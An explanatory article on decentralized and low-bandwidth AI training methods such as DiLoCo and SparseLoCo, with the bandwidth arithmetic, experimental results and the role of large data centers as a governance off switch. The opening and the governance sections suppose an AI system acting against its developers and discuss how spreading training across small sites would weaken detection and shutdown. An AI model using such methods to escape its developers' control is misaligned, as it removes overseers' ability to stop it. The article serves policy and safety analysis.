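# Decentralized and low-bandwidth AI training and the dependence on large data centers

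## Why large AI training runs depend on a few sites

Low-bandwidth training is a family of methods for training a single AI model on groups of chips that sit far apart and exchange little data. Conventional training needs chips that sit close together and exchange a lot of data, so a company puts tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips on one campus, joins them with very fast links, and runs them together on one model for weeks or months. This matters to people who work on AI safety and regulation because a government can find a facility of that size and cut it off. If scattered machines on ordinary internet connections could do the same work, it would be harder to stop whoever was behind it, including an AI system acting against its developers' wishes.

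The added difficulty depends on why training became concentrated at a few sites. The explanation starts with the arithmetic of a single training step.

### What the machines exchange, and how often

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with input text to predict what comes next. A training run is the computation that finds good values for the parameters. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, splits each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of text. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which holds one number for each parameter, showing how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters a little, and the next step begins with new data.

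So the gradient is as long as the model itself. Most of the difficulty in spreading a run over distant machines comes from that.

A large training run would take far too long on a single chip. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same. Epoch AI is a research group that measures the inputs to AI progress, and many of the figures below are its estimates.

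The standard way to share out the work is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and each replica processes a different part of the batch. With M replicas, replica m computes its own gradient g_m. In the simplest version, the machines average these gradients and every replica applies the same update:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m^{(t)}$$

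Here θ is the parameters, t is the step and η is the size of the adjustment. Real optimizers use the average in more elaborate ways, but they still need it first. If the shares of data are equal, the result matches what a single machine would have computed on the whole batch, so splitting the work doesn't reduce quality.

No replica can start the next step until it has the averaged gradients. The forward pass needs no communication between replicas, as the textbook chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains, but at the end of every step each chip has to combine its gradients with those of the other chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team explains that one slow replica therefore delays the entire computation, and a failed one in principle forces the others to redo the step.

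Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, with one group of machines holding the first layers and other groups holding the later ones. Each group sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next group, and gradients pass back through the groups in reverse order.

### What an exchange costs over a slow connection

The gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, if each number is stored in 16 bits. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives a speed of 800 Gbps between chips in the company's newest AI data centers. At half that speed, 400 Gbps, sending the full gradient takes 0.4 seconds. Over a 100 Mbps home connection, it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

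A single 27-minute exchange would be tolerable, but a run might have 100,000 steps. Communication would then take about 11 hours in total over the fast link and five years over the home connection. Both figures are too low, because they count a transfer in only one direction, and a replica has to both send its gradient and receive the combined one.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does the same sum for a much larger model. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in batches of 63 million, which works out to about 235,000 updates. Suppose that every participant holds a full replica, that gradients travel at 32 bits per number, and that the connection runs at 60 Mbps, a typical upload speed for a consumer. Sending and receiving then takes, for each update,

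$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

and 235,000 updates take roughly 5,000 years. The sum leaves out the time the chips spend computing, which hardly matters by comparison.

Nobody would train a model this way, but the number is a useful baseline for judging better methods. Even with 16-bit gradients and a gigabit connection, the same formula gives about 160 years. Epoch AI finds that the largest model that could synchronize over 60 Mbps in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

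### Power, heat and short cables

The need for fast data exchange between chips affects how data centers are built. Microsoft describes the speed of light as a bottleneck in connecting its chips, and it built its Fairwater data center near Atlanta on two floors to shorten the cables between racks. Each rack there draws about 140 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI, a rack in a data center that doesn't do AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

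Large training runs need liquid cooling because their chips produce more heat in a small space than fans and air conditioners can remove. A liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, carries the heat out of the racks and passes it to water. Large cooling machines outside the building then release the heat into the air. A company can't easily move such a run into spare office space, which lacks this equipment.

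Large training runs also need a great deal of electricity. The five largest AI data centers by power in Epoch AI's public database, as of late November 2026, are listed below. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
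| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The data center capacities in that ranking are estimates, which should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%. A site may divide its chips among many jobs, so its total power is an upper limit on what one training run there uses.

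Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. A Google site held the record in August 2024, at 237 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Few places can supply power on this scale. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US generation, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Other countries can still host a few gigawatt-scale sites. Within the United States, developers look for single sites that can get a lot of power quickly, which favors states such as Texas, with plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation. Being close to users matters much less, because generating an answer takes far longer than sending it across an ocean.

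### Large sites as a point of control

All this makes computing power unusually easy to govern, compared with the other things that go into AI. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the case in detail. They named four properties:

- Detectability: large AI clusters fill big industrial buildings, draw a lot of power and need permits.
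- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one computes.
- Supply chain concentration: a small number of companies dominate several of the steps in making AI chips.

A data center can serve as an off switch because its chips are excludable, meaning that others can be kept from using them. Once someone has published an algorithm or a trained model's parameters, others can easily copy them, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. A chip, by contrast, stays in one place and can do only a limited amount of computation. Sastry and colleagues point out that, in the simplest case, whoever has the chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. They expect that operators could also expel hackers who had taken over a cluster once they noticed the intrusion, which monitoring energy and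 computing use could reveal.

The case that large AI training sites can be detected has grown stronger since 2024. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips drawing a little more than 25 MW, and Colossus 2 draws about fifty times as much. Epoch AI has no power to inspect sites, but it finds them through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, and can sometimes infer a building's power from the cooling equipment around it. By September 2026, its tracker covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government could presumably do better, since it can demand records from utilities and chip sellers.

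More than half of the world's AI computing power was missing from Epoch AI's tracker. Epoch AI concentrates on facilities that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW, and says that smaller ones are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power. Some data centers may also be underground or inside other industrial plants. Satellite images of a building also don't show what the chips inside are computing. The owner would have to monitor and report on that work, which raises privacy problems.

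Past regulation has relied directly on co-location. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters. As Sastry and colleagues summarize the rule, it applied to a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, had internal connections faster than 100 Gbps and stood in a single data center. The rule would not have covered a collection of smaller sites on slow links. Developers using such sites would still have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations under a separate part of the order, but the government would have relied on them to disclose the run. Sastry and colleagues noted that training across many data centers, or on lower-quality hardware, might make runs harder to detect if it became more viable.

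### Distributed and decentralized training

Training could be spread across more sites in two different ways, and people often call both "decentralized". Epoch AI's article on internet training, for example, uses the word both for technology giants linking their own gigawatt sites and for volunteers pooling spare machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue for separate terms.

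Distributed training here means a single run that a central organization coordinates across physically distant sites. One example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers, though the distances between them aren't public. Companies split runs mostly to get enough electricity. The largest runs have already needed well over 100 MW, and some projections reach 5 GW or more by 2030, which is hard to get in one location. Microsoft also says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Epoch AI was less convinced that companies would have to split their runs soon, because individual sites were growing fast enough to keep up.

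Decentralized training uses machines that a community contributes, and it aims to work without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote. In 2024, for example, the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections, but Prime Intellect organized the run.

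The two kinds of training rely on much the same technical advances, but they pose different problems for anyone trying to stop a run. If OpenAI trains a model at five sites, it controls all of them, and a court can order it to stop. If a thousand independent contributors in dozens of countries train the model, there may be nobody whose compliance would be enough to end the run. Kryś and colleagues count this loss of an off switch among the main risks of decentralized training.

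In both cases the new methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, reduce how much data the replicas have to exchange. This shortens the 5,000 years but doesn't reduce the 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Kryś and colleagues write that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power "but does not imply that less of it is needed."

If Colossus 2 were split into a thousand equal pieces, each would draw about 1.2 MW and hold around 1,500 H100-equivalents, or some nine racks at the density of Microsoft's Atlanta site. A piece that small would not need a gigawatt power supply or a field of chillers, and it would probably go unnoticed in a satellite image. But together the pieces would still draw 1,246 MW, and someone would still have to obtain nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents and keep them running. Low-bandwidth methods reduce the need to put the chips in one place, but not the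 need for chips and energy. The remaining questions are how much a run loses when its chips are not in the same building, and whether anyone without such a building could gather enough chips for it to matter.

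## Training with rare synchronization: DiLoCo

The simplest way to cut the traffic between distant replicas is to synchronize them less often than every step. Local SGD does this with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting parameters with gradients from random batches of data. Each replica takes H steps on its own data without communicating, then the replicas average their parameters and continue from the average. With H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. If H covers the whole run, it amounts to training several separate models and averaging them once at the end.

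*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) derives how large H can be without slowing convergence. The proof covers strongly convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Suppose M replicas each take T steps, with one example per step. As long as H stays below about √(T/M), the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/(MT), as fast as it would with an exchange at every step. For 100,000 steps, that limit is about 112 with 8 replicas and about 3 with 10,000, give or take a constant factor.

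The limit exists because averaging cancels noise well only if the replicas are close together. Replicas that see different data drift apart, and Stich's bound on their squared distance from the average grows with H². The formula assumes a bowl-shaped error function, which language models don't have, so it doesn't give a safe H for training one. But it suggests that using more replicas requires shorter intervals between averaging.

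### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted local SGD to language models. The team, at Google DeepMind, built on federated learning, which trains a model on many people's phones without collecting their data. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, repeats the following round:

1. Every replica copies the shared model θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which tracks recent gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter.
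3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

For the outer optimizer, Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum, which takes earlier rounds into account as well as the current one. If θ_m is where replica m ends up after its H inner steps, the outer step is

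$$\Delta_m^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_m^{(t)}, \qquad \bar{\Delta}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m^{(t)}$$

$$u^{(t)} = \beta u^{(t-1)} + \bar{\Delta}^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\left(\beta u^{(t)} + \bar{\Delta}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here t counts outer steps, and u is a running total of past pseudo-gradients in which older ones count for less. The outer learning rate α was 0.7 and the outer momentum β was 0.9. This form of the update comes from Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*. They also point out that setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives plain averaging, as in local SGD.

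Only the pseudo-gradients have to cross the slow links. Each has one value per model parameter, like an ordinary gradient, but a replica sends one only every H steps. Each replica keeps its AdamW optimizer state local. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing that state too, which tripled the traffic without improving the model much.

In the DeepSeek-V3 example, an H of 500 reduces the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and cuts the communication time over a home connection from roughly 5,000 years to about 11. That assumes the model would still learn as well, which nobody has shown at that size.

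### A case with one parameter

In a simple example, a model has one parameter and two replicas, A and B. A value of 0 fits A's data best and a value of 2 fits B's data best, so the best compromise is 1. The shared model starts at 11, and H inner steps move each replica 1% of the way to the value that best fits its own data.

In the first round, A moves from 11 to 10.89 and B moves from 11 to 10.91. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.11 and 0.09, which average 0.10. Plain averaging would put the shared model at 10.90. With Nesterov momentum, u is 0.10 and the shared model moves by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.133, to 10.867.

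In the second round, the average pseudo-gradient is slightly smaller, at 0.0987. But u has grown to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.0987 = 0.1887, so the shared model moves by 0.188, almost twice as far as the replicas did. The gap between the two methods then widens:

| Outer steps | Nesterov momentum | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.87 | 10.90 |
| 10 | 7.97 | 10.04 |
| 30 | 1.51 | 8.40 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 4.66 |

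The momentum version does overshoot a little on the way, and is at 0.35 after 50 outer steps.

### Why plain averaging does worse

If the average pseudo-gradient stays the same from round to round, the momentum builds up until each outer step is α/(1 − β) = 7 times as long as the average pseudo-gradient. If it flips sign every round, the outer step is only about 1.03 times as long. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions that persist and barely amplifies movement that keeps reversing, whereas plain averaging takes steps of the same length in both cases.

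This matters because much of each replica's update cancels out in the average. When Douillard and colleagues gave eight replicas the same mix of data, the pseudo-gradients were nearly at right angles to one another. The average of eight equally long vectors at right angles is only about 35% as long as each vector. Plain averaging therefore produces a short step after each long interval, and there are few outer steps to make up for it.

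In their tests, plain averaging did poorly as an outer step, and so did Adam, a close relative of AdamW. They guessed that Nesterov's correction helps when each pseudo-gradient covers hundreds of steps, but they only tried outer learning rates up to 1. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, later proved for convex problems that the best outer learning rate is sometimes above 1, and that a large one can make up for inner steps that are too small. Some of the advantage of momentum may therefore just come from longer outer steps. They also proved that Nesterov momentum in the outer step speeds up convergence for a given number of exchanges.

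Outer momentum can build up noise along with progress. Sharma and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens in a simplified model with quadratic losses. In that model, the error can shrink on average while its typical size grows without limit, and higher outer momentum reduces the amount of noise training can tolerate. Averaging over more replicas helps, but the number needed for stability can grow exponentially with H.

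### The 2023 experiments

The first DiLoCo models were tiny by today's standards, with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. Douillard and colleagues trained them on C4, a large collection of text from web pages. In the main experiment, they took a 150-million-parameter model after 24,000 ordinary training steps and trained eight replicas of it for another 64,000 steps each, with H = 500 and therefore 128 outer steps. Each replica trained on a different kind of text, which should make their updates harder to combine.

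They measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction error (its loss). Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 15 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
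| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism with the same amount of computation while communicating 500 times less often. Using that computation for eight times as many ordinary training steps produced a better model than DiLoCo but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that DiLoCo gets less out of each FLOP and each token.

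The setting also favored the method, because a slow start matters less in a long training run. Eight replicas processed about 270 billion tokens, roughly 90 times what researchers normally consider efficient for a model of that size.

In other tests, raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding replicas, each with the same amount of work, soon stopped helping. Perplexity was 15.02 with 8 replicas, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, although the run with 64 used eight times as much computation as the run with 8.

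### OpenDiLoCo

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) of Prime Intellect repeated the main experiment and published their code. They trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch with eight replicas and H = 500, and it reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute. The replication roughly confirmed that DiLoCo can match data parallelism, but not that it does better.

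Eight replicas also matched data parallelism only at the end of the 88,000 steps. After 44,000 steps they were clearly behind, and Jaghouar and colleagues judged four replicas the more efficient choice for a run of that length. Adding replicas didn't speed up early training the way a larger batch does.

They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four replicas. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500. The run had only 44,000 steps, so H = 500 left 88 outer steps, which they thought might explain the weaker result. If they're right, choosing H requires knowing how many steps the run will have.

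Jaghouar and colleagues also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips each in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, over connections of 127 to 935 Mbps. The replicas trained independently for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then spent about 300 seconds on the exchange, or 6.9% of the total time. The exchange time is close to the estimated 277 seconds needed to send and receive 1.1 billion 16-bit numbers at 127 Mbps. The fastest site also lost some time waiting for the others. Prime Intellect later used the method to train the much larger INTELLECT-1.

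### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo exchanges data rarely but in bursts. Every H steps, each replica sends a pseudo-gradient as large as the whole model, and training stops until the exchange is over. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces three changes to address this.

They first split the model into fragments of three layers each, which take turns synchronizing. With H = 100 and eight fragments, one fragment or another synchronizes about every 12 steps, but each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges. The total amount of data sent doesn't change, but for their 24-layer model, the most that a replica has to send at once falls by a factor of eight.

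The second change lets replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated fragment arrives, a replica blends it with its own version, which it has kept training. This removes most of the waiting, though it doesn't reduce the amount of data sent either. A delay of up to 10 inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2% in a 500-million-parameter model, and the authors recommend a delay of at most 5 steps.

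Finally, the replicas sent each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size, but used 32 bits to add up the numbers they received. This caused no observed loss of quality, whereas dropping some of the values noticeably reduced quality. Sending fewer bits reduces the total data sent, the peak bandwidth and the time each transfer takes.

With all three changes and H = 100, training a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens required exchanging 1.10 terabytes of data, compared with 441 terabytes for data parallelism. That is 400 times less, as expected from 100 times fewer exchanges and a cut from 16 to 4 bits per value. Model quality was nearly the same. After 250 billion tokens, both methods had a loss of 2.45. At 4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.26 with Streaming DiLoCo and 2.25 with data parallelism.

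To separate the effects on speed, Douillard and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed between sites for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. The table gives their results in Gbps, again for H = 100. Each row below DiLoCo adds one change.

| Method | 1B parameters | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| with fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
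| with overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| with 4-bit values | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In this simulation, larger models need less bandwidth when communication overlaps with computation, because their training steps take longer and leave more time to send each fragment. A step takes 4.9 seconds for the 100-billion-parameter model and 0.1 seconds for the smallest model. The simulation leaves out the networks inside each site, and a different number of chips per site would change the step times.

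One or two gigabits per second is modest for a data center but still about 20 to 30 times the 60 Mbps of a home connection. Streaming DiLoCo therefore makes it much easier to link a few data centers but helps less with linking households.

These results also call for caution because most of the experiments used only two replicas. With four replicas, each taking half as many steps, the loss after 25 billion tokens was 2.73 instead of 2.66, although the gap narrowed to 0.02 after 250 billion. The three changes may also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with overlap but without fragments broke down after about 900 steps.

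### How the loss changes with model size and replicas

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo and data parallelism in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. In the main experiments, the replicas synchronized every 30 steps (H = 30). The replicas split each batch between them, so every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter regardless of the number of replicas. They then used trends fitted to these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

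The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180M | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550M | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4B | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10B | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, but it still beats data parallelism, so the outer momentum is useful in itself. Adding replicas raises the loss, but by less in larger models. This benefit of size may be levelling off, since with four replicas the gap to data parallelism was about the same at 10 billion parameters as at 2.4 billion.

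For a company with two or four large sites, these losses are small. The harder case is a run with thousands of small contributors.

### The replica penalty

A 1% higher loss sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly with scale that making up 1% takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as saying that going from 1 to 8 replicas is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If the penalty is a power of the number of replicas, then

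$$8^{p} = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 8} \approx 0.195, \qquad 10{,}000^{0.195} \approx 6$$

So a run with 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data offers a check. For N parameters and M replicas, it gives

$$L \approx 19.226 \, N^{-0.0985} M^{0.0116}$$

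To cancel the effect of M, N has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118. Tokens grow with N, so compute grows with N², and the compute penalty is a factor of about M^0.236, which is 1.6 for 8 replicas and nearly 9 for 10,000. Epoch AI's figures are slightly lower.

Both figures for 10,000 replicas are extrapolated from experiments with at most 8. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, and reaching 10,000 takes about ten more. Epoch AI itself calls the extrapolation naive. The penalty also depends on model size, which a single exponent does not capture. By the same conversion, the penalty for 8 replicas is a factor of about 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.3 at 2.4 billion.

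Some later results suggest that adding replicas raises loss more than the fitted formula predicts. In *LACCO* (2026), going from 8 to 16 replicas raised DiLoCo's loss by 3.8% in a 134-million-parameter model, from 3.029 to 3.143, while the formula predicts a 0.8% increase. Most settings stayed the same as replicas were added, so better tuning might have reduced the difference.

One cause is that the replicas share a fixed batch. If 10,000 replicas split DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each gets 6,300, and its gradients become very noisy. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that AdamW makes this worse because it rescales each gradient before the averaging. If two replicas have gradients of +3 and −1, the average is +1 and the model should move. An optimizer that kept only the sign of each gradient would average +1 and −1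 instead, and the model would not move.

Better methods can reduce the penalty. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 replicas and changed how they combine the pseudo-gradients, so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. Their method beat DiLoCo by a margin that grew with the number of replicas, but it still lost quality as they added more. Belilovsky and colleagues replaced AdamW with other inner optimizers and, at 96 replicas, had up to 6 percentage points less degradation relative to data parallelism than existing methods. A run with 10,000 replicas would have about 80 times as many as the 128 tested.

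The estimate also assumes an H of 30, which is too short for home connections. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging full 32-bit pseudo-gradients every 30 steps over 60 Mbps would take nearly 180 years. Even with 4-bit values, it would take 22 years. Volunteers would need a longer interval, which can reduce model quality further, or stronger compression, as in SparseLoCo. Each volunteer would also need enough memory for a full replica, unless several could share one.

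## Sending less data and splitting the model

Besides synchronizing less often, replicas can send less data each time. They can use fewer bits for each number (quantization), as Streaming DiLoCo does with its 4-bit values, or leave out most of the numbers (sparsification). *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo, a method that combines the two.

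Smaller messages don't help when a machine can't hold the whole model. Several such machines have to split one copy of it between them, which creates a different kind of traffic that is harder to compress.

### How SparseLoCo shrinks an update

Each replica takes H inner steps and computes its pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo. It then divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the k values furthest from zero in each chunk.

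If the replica threw the rest away, small but persistent changes would never reach the shared model. SparseLoCo therefore uses error feedback: the replica stores what it didn't send and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient. In the notation used for DiLoCo, with e for the stored remainder and Q for quantization, replica m computes

$$a_m^{(t)} = \beta e_m^{(t-1)} + \Delta_m^{(t)}, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_m^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(a_m^{(t)}\right)\right), \qquad e_m^{(t)} = a_m^{(t)} - \hat{\Delta}_m^{(t)}$$

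and the outer step is a plain average:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat{\Delta}_m^{(t)}$$

The factor β is 0.95, so old remainders slowly fade.

Suppose a chunk has four values, the replica may send only one per round, and the pseudo-gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) in every round. In the first round, the replica sends the 0.5 and stores the other three. By the second round, the stored 0.3 has shrunk to 0.285. Adding the new 0.3 brings it to 0.585, which is now the largest value, so the replica sends that. Without error feedback, it would only ever send the first value.

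SparseLoCo quantizes the selected values coarsely, sorting them into four bins. It sends a 2-bit bin number for each value, along with a short table of the average value in each bin. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues, the loss was 2.70 with either 2 or 32 bits per value, but 4.79 with 1 bit.

The receiver also needs to know where each value belongs. A position within a chunk of 4,096 takes 12 bits, since 2¹² = 4,096. If the replica keeps 64 values per chunk, the cost is

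$$\frac{64 \times (2 + 12)}{4096} \approx 0.219 \text{ bits per parameter}, \qquad \frac{32}{0.219} \approx 146$$

so the message is 146 times smaller than a full pseudo-gradient with 32-bit values. Most of what remains is positions. The message sizes that Sarfi and colleagues report work out to only 9 to 11 bits per value sent, so a compact encoding of the positions can save somewhat more.

In the DeepSeek-V3 example with H = 30, this would cut the communication time over a home connection from nearly 180 years to about 15 months. That assumes the download shrinks as much as the upload, which gets harder with many replicas. If each replica sends its own random 1.56% of the positions, 100 replicas together cover 79% of them, so the combined update is no longer sparse. Real replicas would overlap more, but a run with thousands of them would still have a much larger download than upload.

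### What the compression does to the model

Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas, using H = 15 for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. The total in the table is the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Values sent | Exchanges | Total sent per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
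| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo and nearly matched data parallelism when it sent only 3.12% of each message, about 900 times less data than data parallelism. To explain the improvement over DiLoCo, Sarfi and colleagues favor the idea that the unsent remainder, which SparseLoCo stores, serves the same function as DiLoCo's outer momentum, because both accumulate changes that persist from round to round. In support of this, they found that removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. Giving each replica its own momentum, and deleting the largest 25% of its entries after every round, brought the loss back to 2.76.

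Simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo doesn't work, even with error feedback. This is probably because the outer momentum keeps reapplying the few directions that were sent, so they dominate later updates. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum for this reason.

The results are less flattering at longer intervals. The next table is for the same model size with H = 50.

| Method | Values sent | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
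|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| SparseLoCo | 6.25% | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo | 25% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.02 |

The 146-fold compression corresponds to sending 1.56% of the values, at which SparseLoCo does worse than DiLoCo. SparseLoCo has to send more values to do better than DiLoCo with all three numbers of replicas. Sending 6.25% gives a 37-fold reduction by the same calculation. Longer intervals between exchanges need denser messages, presumably because more steps change more of the parameters, so the savings from exchanging less often and from sending fewer values don't simply multiply.

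SparseLoCo also doesn't eliminate the replica penalty. With 32 replicas, its best loss is 7% higher than data parallelism's. The gap was smaller for a larger model of 2 billion parameters, trained with 16 replicas and H = 50. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and DiLoCo 2.37. Covenant AI, where several of SparseLoCo's developers work, has since used the method to train Covenant-72B, but nobody trained a centralized copy of that model for comparison.

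DeMo (Decoupled Momentum) also appears in the first table. According to *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), each machine builds up its own momentum and shares only the fast-moving components. The messages are small, but DeMo sends one after every step, so over long distances the machines would have to wait for one another 2,445 times in this experiment instead of 163. The original DeMo also assumes that the whole model fits on one chip. *DeToNATION* relaxes that assumption with a variant that spreads each replica over the chips of one site and uses DeMo's compression only between sites.

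### How large a model a small site can hold

A replica needs much more memory for training than the model takes up on disk. In a common setup with AdamW, each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit value used in the forward and backward passes
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a precise 32-bit copy, so that tiny updates don't get lost in rounding
- 8 bytes for the two running averages that AdamW keeps

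Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, enough for 40 billion parameters, while a gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold 1.5 billion. One replica of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would need 10.7 terabytes, or 17 of those servers.

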